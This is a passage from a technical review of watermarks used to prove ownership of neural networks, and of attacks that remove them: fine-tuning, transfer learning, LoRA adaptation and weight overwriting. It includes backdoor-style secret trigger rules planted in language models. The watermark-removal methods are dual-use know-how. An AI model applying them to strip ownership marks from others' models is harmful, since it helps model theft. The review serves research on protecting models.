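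When $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$, so the relevant score is roughly the 16th percentile. On CIFAR-10, with text-stamped triggers, that score was 51%, meaning that about 16% of the noisy copies scored below it. An attack moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The worst case for the owner is that all the low-scoring copies lie beyond a flat boundary one unit from the centre and the attacker heads straight for it. Once the centre has moved one unit, it reaches the boundary and half of the cloud lies beyond it. Until then, more than half of the copies still score at least 51%, so the median does too.

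Bansal and colleagues estimated the percentiles from 10,000 noisy copies, so the 16th percentile is near the 1,587th lowest score. They used a slightly lower rank to allow for sampling error. The table gives the guaranteed trigger-set accuracy, in per cent, at $\sigma = 1$. The "unrelated" triggers are handwritten digits.

| Length of change, $\epsilon$ | Percentile used | CIFAR-10, text | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-10, unrelated | MNIST, text |
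|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 34 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.6 | 27 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 93 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 51 | 47 | 35 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A guaranteed accuracy ensures survival only if it exceeds the threshold. All the triggers of one kind share a label here, and Lukas and colleagues measured a threshold of 48.7% for noisy images with a shared label, so 47% would fall short. However, their threshold is for ordinary accuracy, and an owner would need to measure a new one for the median of noisy copies. The guarantee applies only to that median and does not cover the black-box score.

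More noise strengthens the guarantee but lowers accuracy. Raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.2 increased the guaranteed score for a change of length 1 from 51% to 98%, while test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.0% to 84.2%. Bansal and colleagues could not train a network at $\sigma = 1.5$ with the same training settings.

### How far retraining moves the weights

A length of 1 is small for such a network. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so if all of them changed equally, each would change by only 0.0003. Bansal and colleagues measured how far their attacks moved the weights from the marked network:

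| Attack | After epoch 1 | After epoch 5 | After epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels, learning rate 0.0001 | 2.85 | 5.48 | 8.45 |
| CIFAR-10, true labels, learning rate 0.001 | 19.93 | 31.34 | 45.73 |
| CIFAR-10, soft labels, learning rate 0.001 | 19.29 | 22.75 | 27.34 |
| MNIST, true labels, learning rate 0.001 | 19.40 | 27.59 | 38.10 |
| MNIST, soft labels, learning rate 0.001 | 20.35 | 30.29 | 41.10 |

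If the weights moved steadily through the first epoch on CIFAR-10, they would travel a distance of 1 in about a third of an epoch at the lower learning rate and a twentieth at the higher one. The guarantee probably lapses sooner, because these attacks used Adam, whose first update moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. At a rate of 0.001, that would move 11 million weights a combined distance of about 3.3, so a single update could be enough to void the guarantee.

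Fine-tuning attacks by Bansal and colleagues moved the weights much farther than a distance of 1.8 and left the network useful. A guarantee that covered those networks would be valuable, even if it also covered some broken ones. Bansal and colleagues argue, however, that guarantees beyond 1.8 would be meaningless, because a change of that length in the most damaging direction reduces a CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy to 8.4%.

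*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* approaches the problem from the other side, by limiting how far the attacker can get. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the learning rates of all the updates add up to at most $S$, then plain SGD cannot move the weights farther than

$$\|\theta_T - \theta_w\| \le G S,$$

where $\theta_w$ are the marked weights and $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ updates. The real distance can be much shorter, and the bound does not carry over directly to Adam. And a short distance protects the watermark only if the owner has separately shown that it tolerates changes of that length.

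### Why a watermark can outlast its guarantee

The white-box score in the CIFAR-10 experiment was still 100% after 50 epochs, although the weights had moved more than 45 times the guaranteed distance in the first ten epochs. A watermark can survive beyond that distance because the guarantee has to hold even for the most harmful direction of weight change, and fine-tuning usually moves the weights in a different direction.

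In the worst case described above, only movement towards the boundary matters. In a space of 11 million dimensions, a random change of length 19.93 typically moves the weights about 0.006 in any one chosen direction ($19.93/\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.006$), so the score would barely change. The same cancellation protects a bit stored in a sum over many weights. But fine-tuning is not random, and some of its movement may well be harmful. The time-limited attacks that reduced the white-box score to zero must have moved the weights in a harmful direction.

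The direction in which the weights move also matters. Bansal and colleagues suggest that stronger attacks move the weights farther, and this holds when they compare learning rates. On MNIST, however, retraining with soft labels moved the weights slightly farther in the first ten epochs than retraining with true labels, yet it removed none of the triggers. After 50 epochs, every trigger still worked with soft labels, compared with only about half with true labels.

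In *Towards Robust Model Watermark via Reducing Parametric Vulnerability*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the direction fine-tuning moved one watermarked network with the direction that most weakened its responses to the triggers. They measured distance as a fraction of the length of the network's weight vector. Fine-tuning moved the weights by 0.14 and removed most of the watermark while keeping test accuracy high. Searching in the most damaging direction, they found a network with almost no watermark within 0.03. A guarantee that the watermark would survive every possible change to the weights could therefore cover less than a quarter of the distance that fine-tuning moved them.

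To address this, they look for such networks while embedding the watermark. Before each update, they estimate which change to the weights would harm the watermark most, limiting its size to 2% of the weight vector's length. They apply that change to a temporary copy and use the copy's errors on the trigger inputs to adjust the real network. Because they estimate the change with a single gradient step, it may not be the worst one, and the method offers no guarantee.

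### Restoring a faded watermark

Ngo and colleagues test both of these trigger-set schemes and three others: the original scheme of Adi and colleagues, ROWBACK, and entangled watermarking. ROWBACK trains different layers in turn to spread the watermark through the network. Entangled watermarking trains the network to represent trigger images and ordinary images in similar ways, so that removing the watermark should also harm the main task.

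Ngo and colleagues used 200 triggers for each network. They gave the owner 70% of the remaining CIFAR-10 training images (about 34,900) and the attacker 30% (about 14,900). The triggers were noisy images, images stamped with text, photographs of house numbers, or images with small distortions computed to mislead a classifier. In some trials every trigger was labeled "airplane", and in others the triggers had various labels. They tested ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, but used only ResNet-18 for ROWBACK and entangled watermarking.

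The attacker fine-tuned each network for 50 epochs with Adam, at a learning rate of 0.0001, 0.0005 or 0.001. All five watermarks weakened, ROWBACK the most in most cases, and none was consistently better than the others. Triggers that shared a label usually survived better than triggers with various labels, especially in the transformer. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a single odd rule takes up less of a network's capacity than several, and that a single label has more examples than each of several labels would. However, a shared label also makes it easier to reach a high score by chance.

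The recovery mentioned earlier came from training for 30 epochs on the owner's original images. After attacks at the lowest learning rate, it brought some watermarks of noisy images back to as much as 100%. With batches of 256, the recovery took about 4,100 updates, compared with about 2,900 for the attack, though the recovery used learning rates no higher than 0.0002.

### Basins in the loss surface

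Ngo and colleagues explain the recovery by picturing the network's error as a landscape, where each position is one setting of the weights and the height is the error at that setting. Training moves the network downhill into a basin, a region of low error surrounded by higher ground. The owner's training ends at a point where the error is low on both the ordinary images and the triggers. Fine-tuning moves the network to a point where the error is still low on the ordinary images but not on the triggers. If that point is still in the same basin, training on the owner's images can move the network back towards the original low point, where the triggers also work.

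Independent evidence suggests that fine-tuning often stays within one basin. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) trained networks on new image collections, including clip art and chest X-rays, starting from either ImageNet pre-trained weights or random weights. They then tested mixtures of two trained networks' weights along the straight line between them. The mixtures worked well when both networks started from the same pre-trained weights. When both started from random weights, performance collapsed partway along the line, even if those starting weights were identical. On clip art, the distance between the two networks' weights was 178 for the pre-trained pair and 822 for the randomly initialized pair.

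That result concerns only the main task. A network can stop responding correctly to its triggers without leaving a basin of this kind, as happens in a successful attack. The result also does not fully explain recovery, because loss on the owner's clean images can be low whether or not the watermark works. Something else must bring the network back to a point where it does. Perhaps the original training fitted those particular images so closely that relearning them reverses many of the same weight changes.

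Ngo and colleagues traced the path of ResNet-18's weights on two-dimensional maps of the trigger error. The path turned sharply when retraining on the owner's images began, and in most cases headed towards lower error. The main exception was entangled watermarking with distorted images. The maps reduce millions of dimensions to two, and Ngo and colleagues warn that the positions of earlier points do not match their actual errors well. The maps also cover only attacks at the lowest learning rate, so they help illustrate the explanation but are a weak test of it.

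Recovery failed or became unreliable in several situations:

- **Triggers stamped with text.** These recovered poorly and sometimes got worse. They look almost the same as ordinary images, so learning the correct labels for similar images may undo the assigned ones. The photographs of house numbers, which have little in common with CIFAR-10 images, recovered most clearly.
- **Larger learning rates.** Noisy triggers showed no clear recovery after the two stronger attacks, particularly in the transformer. Distorted images often recovered after attacks at 0.0005 but not always. This fits the basin explanation, since larger steps are more likely to carry a network out of its basin.
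- **Copies trained from the stolen network's answers.** Here the attacker trained a new network on the owner's images, labelled by the marked one. Retraining it with the true labels did not strengthen the watermark. A new network probably ends up in a different basin, as the results of Neyshabur and colleagues would suggest.

Ngo and colleagues also tried to slow the fading by training on one batch of the owner's images after every two of the attacker's, at a learning rate of 0.0005. In ResNet-18, this helped entangled watermarks most. It also helped noisy triggers and house numbers, though their scores still fluctuated. In the transformer, it made no difference or sped up the fading. The basin explanation doesn't obviously explain the transformer result.

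### Were there unmarked controls?

An owner trying to restore a watermark in a suspect network would need either permission to fine-tune it through an online service or a neutral party to retrain it. Ngo and colleagues expect this retraining to raise the score only of marked networks, but they report no restoration test on unmarked ones. They use their clean networks, which have test accuracies of 87.9% for ResNet-18 and 77.1% for the transformer, only to measure how much watermarking lowers accuracy.

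The copies trained on the stolen network's outputs are a partial substitute for an unmarked network. They were never trained on trigger images, and retraining them on the owner's images did not raise their scores, which suggests that training on those images alone does not produce the trigger labels. But some of these copies scored high before retraining. One transformer labeled 96.5% of the house numbers "airplane". It may have picked this up from the marked network, or small transformers trained on CIFAR-10 may tend to classify house numbers as airplanes. Only testing an unmarked transformer could show which explanation is right.

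### Why the owner's own data can make a weak test

If the owner's images can repair a watermark, an attacker who retrains on them may repair and damage it at the same time. A high score afterward could mean that the watermark tolerates change, or that the data kept restoring the weights. Running more epochs does not show which explanation is right, because it adds to both effects. Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, for example, ran 100 epochs on the original training data, so their result is weaker evidence about retraining on fresh data than the number of epochs suggests.

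The REFIT attack removed watermarks by fine-tuning on the owner's images at a large learning rate, so using those images does not always protect the watermark. The weakest test of survival is therefore fine-tuning on the owner's images with small updates.

An experimenter can measure the effect by running the attack twice from the same marked network, once with a sample of the owner's images and once with an equal number of fresh ones, keeping the optimiser, learning rate and number of updates the same. If the watermark fades only in the run with fresh images, the owner's data were protecting it. To test whether a faded watermark is recoverable, the experimenter can retrain one copy of the attacked network on the owner's images and another on fresh images, then do the same with unmarked models. If the watermark score rose only in the marked network retrained on the owner's images, that would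 be much better evidence for the basin explanation than a recovery without controls.

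## What happens when many watermarks face the same attack

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or two watermarks, each with its own network, data, learning rate and threshold, so their results are hard to compare. In 2021, two research groups each tested 11 watermarking methods against a common set of attacks. Seven methods appear in both studies. In most papers since then, researchers have gone back to testing their own watermark with an attack they chose themselves.

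### Eleven trigger sets on five datasets

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) attacked 55 marked networks, one for each combination of 11 kinds of trigger set and five datasets: MNIST, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The attacker received half of the test images, which the owner had not trained on. For CIFAR-10, that meant 5,000 images, a tenth as many as the owner had. To protect test accuracy, the attacker also used images from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks, and labelled them with the marked network's predictions.

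The attacker retrained each network for 10 epochs with Adam. The learning rate was 0.01 for MNIST, 0.0001 for TinyImageNet and 0.0005 for nearly all the other networks. Lee and colleagues chose these rates after trial runs. They did not count an attack as successful if test accuracy dropped by more than 5%.

They varied the threshold, which is the trigger-set accuracy the owner needs. The attack removed 19 of the 55 watermarks at a threshold of 10% and 36 at a threshold of 80%. The table gives trigger-set accuracy after the attack, in per cent. An asterisk marks a score below 80% that does not count as removal because the network lost too much accuracy.

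| Triggers or method | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Removed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 0 of 5 |
| Noisy images | 6 | 84 | 99 | 0 | 94 | 2 of 5 |
| Passport layers | 14 | 43 | 14* | 74* | 3* | 2 of 5 |
| Abstract images | 51 | 51 | 60 | 100 | 26* | 3 of 5 |
| Exponential weighting | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5* | 1* | 3 of 5 |
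| Stamped images | 57 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 13* | 4 of 5 |
| Slightly distorted images | 35 | 79 | 24 | 66 | 13* | 4 of 5 |
| Encoder-made images | 20 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 8* | 4 of 5 |
| Entangled watermark | 100 | 27 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 4 of 5 |
| Signature pattern | 40 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 of 5 |
| DeepSigns | 11 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 5 |

The inventors of eight of these methods had already tested them against fine-tuning. Only one of the eight, the trigger set of unrelated images, stayed above 80% on all five datasets, and it never fell below 92%. Lee and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier fine-tuning tests were too weak.

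Their counts depend heavily on the threshold, and neither 10% nor 80% is based on a false-positive rate. For 100 triggers with random labels and ten classes, 28 matches are enough to identify a watermark at a false-positive rate of one in a million, and networks with more classes need fewer. The abstract images scored between 26% and 100%. If their labels were random, as in the 2018 design, the owner could still recognise all five networks, although the 80% threshold counts three of those watermarks as removed. The 10% threshold can be too low. DeepSigns scored 11% on MNIST, about what an unmarked network would get by guessing among ten classes, but it is not among the 19 watermarks counted as removed.

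Three of the 36 removals are weak evidence of the attack's strength, because the entangled watermark had scored only about 16% to 63% on those networks before the attack. The nine results marked with asterisks may understate its strength, because the attack did lower the watermark score and a better-tuned version might have kept the network useful. Six of the nine are CIFAR-100 networks. Lee and colleagues observed that removal attacks tend to reduce accuracy more when a dataset has more classes, so a watermark can seem durable on CIFAR-100 because the attack was poorly tuned.

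To find out why some triggers lasted, Lee and colleagues measured how much they had to distort a trigger image before a CIFAR-10 network changed its prediction. Unrelated and noisy images needed larger distortions than the triggers of the two weakest methods, so retraining had to shift the network's class boundaries further to flip their labels. Lee and colleagues also credit the fact that all images in the unrelated set share one label, as do all images in the noisy set, for much the same reason as Ngo and colleagues.

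A shared label cannot be the whole explanation. Lukas and colleagues describe stamped images and entangled triggers as sharing a label too, yet the attack removed both from four of the five networks. Unlike unrelated images, stamped images have close counterparts among the attacker's correctly labelled ones. The attacker's extra pictures may even have helped to preserve the watermark based on unrelated images, because the marked network supplied their labels.

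Attackers who also knew which method the owner had used could remove several watermarks that had survived this attack, including some made of unrelated images.

### Eleven methods against a wider range of attacks

Lukas and colleagues tested more attacks on fewer datasets (CIFAR-10 and full-size ImageNet), and included watermarks stored in the weights. They used the data split and five-point accuracy limit described earlier. Because they measured each threshold on unmarked networks, their verdicts are easier to interpret than those based on a fixed threshold of 10% or 80%.

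They do not list separate results for FTLL, RTLL, FTAL and RTAL, but some can be inferred from their broader findings. No attack that modifies the stolen model's weights removed the entangled watermark on ImageNet, so all four failed against it, as they did against the watermark of Uchida and colleagues. Lee and colleagues had found entangled watermarks weak, but most of the ones they tested had low scores before any attack.

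Lukas and colleagues reported separate results for a closely related attack, the two-phase attack of Shafieinejad and colleagues. They ran its first phase for five epochs on CIFAR-10, with a weight penalty about 100 times stronger than in the original training. The attack removed five of the 11 watermarks: stamped images, abstract images, slightly distorted images, the entangled watermark and BlackMarks. On ImageNet, where the first phase lasted one epoch, it removed only two. The unrelated-image and noisy-image watermarks survived on both datasets. This agrees with the 2021 results for unrelated images and partly agrees with those for noisy images.

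No watermark withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove any of the 11 watermarks while lowering the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, removal lowered accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark and by at most two for the rest.

No single attack removed every watermark on both datasets. The most effective was transfer learning, in which the attacker takes a network that someone else trained on other pictures, replaces its output layer and trains it for about five epochs on the stolen network's outputs. This resembles RTAL, but the starting weights never contained the watermark, so the watermark can reach the new network only through those outputs. Lukas and colleagues conclude that transfer learning removed all 11 watermarks on CIFAR-10, although their table lists one of them, DAWN, as surviving. On ImageNet, the noisy-images and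 BlackMarks watermarks survived. Only a combination of transfer learning and label smoothing, which trains a network on deliberately less confident labels, removed every watermark on both datasets.

The two studies disagree about which attack is most dangerous. At the 80% threshold, Lee and colleagues removed 36 watermarks by fine-tuning, 26 by training a new network on the watermarked network's outputs, and seven by pruning. Lukas and colleagues found that training a new network worked best. The attacker's data probably explain the difference. Lukas and colleagues gave this attacker the whole training set without its labels. Lee and colleagues gave it only half the test set and some unrelated pictures, and with so little suitable data, the copies for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet lost too much accuracy.

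Computing costs hardly limited the attacker in these experiments. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training their ImageNet network from scratch cost about $43 in rented processor time, and transfer learning about $10. For networks of this size, a thief gains more from avoiding data collection than from saving computation.

### A perfect score after 100 epochs

A watermark may have a high survival rate because it is durable or because the attack was mild. Results for other watermarks in the same experiment can help distinguish the two, as they do for NeuralMark. NeuralMark is the weight watermark proposed in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* and builds on the 2017 method of Uchida and colleagues.

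The owner hashes a secret matrix into 256 unpredictable bits, from which nobody can feasibly recover the matrix. These bits are the watermark, and they also select the weights that will carry it. The owner lines up repeated copies of the bits with a layer's weights and keeps only the weights matched with a 1. After four rounds of this filtering, about a sixteenth of the weights remain. The owner averages these in groups and embeds the bits in the averages, much as in the 2017 method. The filtering is mainly a defence against forged watermarks and against attackers who embed their own bits over the owner's, while the averaging is meant to help against fine-tuning.

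In the main test of fine-tuning, the owner trained each image classifier for 200 epochs, at a learning rate of 0.01 for the first 100, 0.001 for the next 50 and 0.0001 for the last 50. The attacker then reset the output layer and retrained all layers for 100 epochs at 0.001 on a different dataset. The experimenters tried four pairs of datasets, such as CIFAR-100 followed by CIFAR-10, on two network designs. NeuralMark kept all 256 bits in all eight cases. The experimenters set no fixed accuracy limit, but the retrained networks did about as well as unmarked networks trained the same way. On CIFAR-10, for example, the marked ResNet-18 reached 93.7% and the unmarked one 93.2%.

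This attack was harsher than one would expect from its learning rate. Running 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 takes about 78,000 updates. The learning rates summed over all updates come to 78, compared with 30 for the 2018 attack by Adi and colleagues. The attack also used images that were new to the network, and its learning rate was ten times the owner's final rate.

But the older watermarks survived too. In the same eight tests, the 2017 method kept between 92.2% and 100% of its bits. The lowest score is 236 correct bits out of 256, and 167 are enough for a false-positive rate of one in a million. It also passes NeuralMark's far stricter threshold of 88.29%, or 227 bits, which an unrelated key would reach with probability below $2^{-128}$. Two other weight watermarks did even better than the 2017 method. The test therefore supports the claim that NeuralMark survives ordinary fine-tuning,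 but it cannot show that an owner would gain much by switching to it, because all four watermarks survived every test.

The version of *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* published at AAAI 2026 gives more prominence to the attack mentioned earlier that updates only the marked layers and the output layer. When a ResNet-18 moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the 2017 method dropped to 70.3%, or 180 bits, while NeuralMark kept every bit. This advantage matters little in practice, because a thief would have no reason to choose an attack that leaves the networks right only about half of the time, compared with 72% after retraining all layers.

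The move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 is more informative. Retraining only those layers lowered the accuracy of the network with the 2017 watermark by about four percentage points compared with retraining everything, which a five-point limit would allow. The watermark ended with 220 correct bits, so it fails if the owner requires 227 and passes easily if the owner requires 167.

The experimenters raised the learning rate in an attack that also embeds a rival watermark, but not in their fine-tuning tests. As in those tests, they ran the attack for 100 epochs, moving a ResNet-18 from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of the owner's bits that remained correct and the accuracy of the NeuralMark network, both as percentages.

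| Learning rate | 2017 method | NeuralMark | Accuracy with NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 100 | 93.65 |
| 0.005 | 73.0 | 99.6 | 91.76 |
| 0.01 | 62.1 | 92.2 | 91.58 |
| 0.1 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 75.2 |

The rival watermark contributed to the damage, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. They are better evidence that NeuralMark is sturdier than its 2017 predecessor. At a learning rate of 0.01, the older method had only 159 correct bits, too few for a false-positive rate of one in a million, while NeuralMark still had 236. At 0.1, NeuralMark's score was down to chance, and accuracy was 16 points lower than at 0.01. The experimenters tried no learning rate in between, so a rate in that range might remove the watermark while leaving the network useful.

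### Watermarks meant to outlast copying

Some newer trigger sets are meant for networks that are available only through a website. A thief can query such a network, train a new one on its answers, and then fine-tune the copy to remove any watermark it inherited. In 2026, Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive copying followed by removal in *Class-feature Watermark*.

The first experiments tested removal alone on four existing watermarks. The attacker had 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, or 2,500. None of eight earlier removal methods worked against all four watermarks, and the results depended strongly on the method. The entangled watermark still scored 99.98% on its triggers after one method based on fine-tuning, but only 22.9% after another, not far above the 17.5% that unmarked networks averaged on the same triggers.

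Xiao and colleagues then designed their own removal attack, which combines fine-tuning with altered images to shift the boundaries between classes. Although the attacker had little data, the attack lowered all four scores to between 4% and 10%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.15 percentage points. By their own figures, only two of the four scores ended below those of unmarked networks, although Xiao and colleagues write that all four did. The other two ended at 7.6% and 9.8%, while unmarked networks scored about 1% and 1.5%. With enough triggers, an owner might still detect such a difference.

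The new watermark uses images of many kinds that have nothing to do with the task, rather than ordinary images with an added pattern. The owner trains the network to assign them all to one class. Retraining may change how the network classifies these images, but many of them tend to move to the same new class. The owner therefore adds the share of images that receive the assigned label to the share that receive one other label, the one they typically drift to. Unmarked networks score between 7% and 15% by this measure.

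When the attacker worked directly on the marked networks, the new watermark still scored about 95% or more. When the attacker copied the network first and attacked the copy, the scores ranged from 65% to 89% across image, text and audio tasks. (The paper's abstract gives 70.15% as the minimum, but the results include 64.67% for a 20-class version of CIFAR-100.) All these scores were well above those of unmarked networks. But the attack was designed for other watermarks. It exploits the boundary between an ordinary image and its altered version, and the new watermark has no such pairs, so surviving it is weaker evidence than surviving an attack designed for this watermark.

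In *T2S*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the owner simulate the theft of a watermarked network. The owner trains a copy on the network's outputs and measures the copy's error on the trigger set, then adjusts the original network so that the next copy will do better. These steps alternate for one or two epochs. The simulated thief uses the owner's training data and the same network design, which Mei and colleagues regard as the worst case. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, a single epoch of this tuning sharply raised the watermark score in real copies of the network.

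For attacks after the copying, their threat model includes pruning, storing the weights at lower precision and a second round of copying, but not fine-tuning. A watermark that carries over to a new network trained on the original's answers is closely tied to the main task. That may also help it survive retraining, but an owner would need a separate test to know.

### Removal without any retraining

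A watermark that survives fine-tuning can still be vulnerable to other changes to the weights. *Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no data or training. It splits the weights of a convolutional layer into coarse and fine components, much as image compression does with a photograph, and overwrites the finest ones. The network hardly depends on the finest components, but overwriting them changes weights throughout the layer.

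Zhang and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network with the 2017 watermark. The share of correct bits fell from 100% to 69.14%, and test accuracy fell from 83.09% to 82.21%. In the NeuralMark experiments, by comparison, 100 epochs of fine-tuning all layers left at least 92% of the bits correct.

They count this as a defeat of the watermark, but that again depends on the threshold. If the watermark had 256 bits, as in the original design, 69.14% is 177 correct bits. That is enough at a false-positive rate of one in a million, but not under NeuralMark's stricter rule.

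### Long tests that change little

*ComMark* (2025) describes a fine-tuning attack that runs for 100 epochs on part of the labelled training data but updates only the last layer. *X-Mark* (2026) proposes a watermark for medical image collections that carries over to any network trained on them. Its test fine-tunes only the fully connected layers near the output, for up to 100 epochs on a tenth of the unmarked images, and the watermark score barely changed. Both attacks resemble FTLL, the mildest of the 2018 procedures.

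*StealthMark* (2026), a paper on networks that outline structures in medical images, reports only a slight drop in the watermark score after five epochs of fine-tuning on 1%, 10% or 25% of the owner's training images. Five epochs on 1% of the images amount to a twentieth of one pass over the full training set, and five on 25% amount to one and a quarter passes. The network had also seen those images before.

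*ArmSSL* runs its attack until convergence. The attack is more demanding because it updates all layers. The watermark passed with a p-value well below the lenient limit of 0.05.

The table compares these settings. A dash means that the description of the attack gives no figure.

| Study | Attacker's data | Learning rate | Length and layers | Accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Half of the test set, plus other pictures with borrowed labels | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 10 epochs | 5% loss |
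| Lukas and colleagues | A third of the training set | – | Last layer or all layers | 5 points |
| *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* | A different dataset | 0.001 | 100 epochs, all layers | No fixed limit |
| Xiao and colleagues | 5% of CIFAR-10 | – | – | No fixed limit; lost up to 1.15 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | None | No retraining | No fixed limit; lost 0.88 points |
| *ArmSSL* | The new task's dataset | 0.001 | Until convergence, all layers | – |
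| *ComMark* | Part of the training set | – | 100 epochs, last layer | – |
| *X-Mark* | 10% of the unmarked images | – | Up to 100 epochs, fully connected layers | – |
| *StealthMark* | 1% to 25% of the training set | – | 5 epochs | – |

The missing learning rates and accuracy limits matter because the accuracy limit restricts how high the learning rate can go. *SEW* (2026), which proposes a trigger-set watermark that responds to a narrower range of inputs, reports that higher learning rates removed more of the watermark but also lowered test accuracy. An experimenter can fix the accuracy limit first, raise the learning rate until accuracy falls to that limit, and then report the lowest watermark score found along the way.

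## Retraining tests for language, image-generation and robot models

A matched split suits networks that a researcher can train from scratch in a few hours, like the CIFAR-10 classifiers in most of the experiments above. Nobody halves the training data of a large language model or a text-to-image generator, because the developer would have to repeat the most expensive part of the work just to run the test.

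People who obtain a language, image-generation or robot model usually adapt it by training it on a modest set of examples, often for a task the owner did not anticipate. Many update only a small number of added weights. Experimenters therefore fix the number of examples or training steps, vary the task and the adaptation method, and judge the retrained model's usefulness by its score on the new task. A determined company can retrain a model far more heavily than experimenters did in any of the tests below. Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5, for example, took about three times as much computation as the original training.

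### Low-rank adapters

The most popular shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, cite a count of more than 100,000 LoRA adapters that people have shared on public sites. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is a $b \times a$ matrix, then $B$ is $b \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times a$, where $r$ is a small number called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but with a rank of 8 the user trains only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The user can distribute $A$ and $B$ as a separate file, the adapter, or add $BA$ to $W$ and distribute the merged weights.

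Retraining with a low-rank adapter tests a watermark differently from retraining the whole model, because the original weights stay frozen. If the watermark is in those weights and the attacker distributes the adapter separately, an owner with white-box access can still read every bit, however long the attacker trained. Training can still remove a watermark in the model's behaviour, because the adapter can change any answer. The adapter's rank limits the directions in which it can change the effective weights, but not the size of the change. When the adapter is the valuable part, the owner has to watermark the adapter.

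### Secret questions for a tuned language model

In *Double-I Watermark* (2024), Li, Yao and colleagues propose a watermark to protect companies that tune a language model on their own data through another firm's service. They came closer than most to a matched split by randomly dividing a public set of finance questions and answers into two halves of 22,960 examples, one for the owner and one for the attacker. Only the customisation data is split this way, since both parties build on the same pretrained model, LLaMA-1 or LLaMA-2 with seven billion weights.

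The watermark is a secret rule for answering yes-or-no questions. In one version, the owner adds training examples with the question "(listen) Does the following sentence begin with a fruit?" The assigned answer is "Yes" if the sentence starts with the letters "ms" and "No" if it starts with another pair, such as "kp". The "ms" examples form the trigger set, and the others form a reference set.

The reference set is needed because language models strongly favor some answers even without a watermark. Before any watermarking, LLaMA-1 answered "Yes" to a plain version of the fruit question for 190 of 200 random sentences and never answered "No". An owner who scored only the triggers would have found a nearly perfect watermark in an unwatermarked model. Li and colleagues also considered teaching the model a single false fact, such as that the capital of America is California. They rejected this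 because further tuning tends to produce an answer that is neither the true fact nor the false one, and the owner would then need the model's internal probabilities to find any trace of the watermark.

To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 trigger questions and 100 reference questions and applies Fisher's exact test to the answers. Given the total number of "Yes" answers, the test calculates how likely they are to be split this unevenly between the two sets by chance. Li and colleagues declare the watermark present if this p-value is below $10^{-8}$.

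Such a strict threshold is sensible because one unmarked model answered "Yes" to 27 triggers and 56 reference questions, for a p-value of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. The difference was in the opposite direction from the one a watermark would produce, but it shows that a meaningless prefix can change an unmarked model's answers. A small p-value means that the prefix affects the answers, but the owner still has to rule out the same effect in unmarked models. The controls covered only 12 combinations of model, tuning method and secret rule.

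The attacker trained for three epochs in batches of four, or about 17,200 updates, with the same settings as the owner. If the owner had tuned all the weights, the watermark survived whether the attacker tuned all the weights or used LoRA. In both cases, all 100 triggers got a "Yes" and all 100 reference questions got a "No". The watermark weakened only when both parties used LoRA. The table gives the number of "Yes" answers out of 100 when both used LoRA, averaged over five sets of questions.

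| Secret rule | LLaMA-1, triggers | LLaMA-1, reference | LLaMA-2, triggers | LLaMA-2, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ms" at the start of the sentence | 98 | 61 | 44 | 3 |
| "mm" anywhere in a list of letter pairs | 84 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Two dollar signs before the question | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 |

The first row shows two kinds of damage. LLaMA-2 stopped responding to more than half of the triggers. LLaMA-1 still responded to 98% of them, but it had also begun to say "Yes" to most reference questions, a problem that trigger-set accuracy alone would not reveal. The LLaMA-1 watermark has the weakest p-value of the six, $1.15 \times 10^{-11}$, which still passes the threshold.

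Li and colleagues suggest that LoRA watermarks are more fragile because the adapter has so few weights (0.12% of the total here) that further tuning is more likely to disturb the ones that carry the watermark. LoRA tuning also used a learning rate ten times that of full tuning (0.0003 against 0.00003), but this can't fully explain the difference, because the same LoRA attack left the watermarks in fully tuned models intact. Li and colleagues advise owners who use LoRA to embed several secret rules at once, since a second round of tuning is unlikely to erase them all.

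### A watermark inside the adapter

Oh and colleagues mark the adapter's weights instead of its answers. During training, the owner places a fixed secret $r \times r$ matrix $C$ between the trainable matrices $B$ and $A$, which adapt to it, so the correction is $BCA$. Afterwards the owner factors $C$ as $C_1C_2$ and publishes $B' = BC_1$ and $A' = C_2A$, which look like an ordinary adapter.

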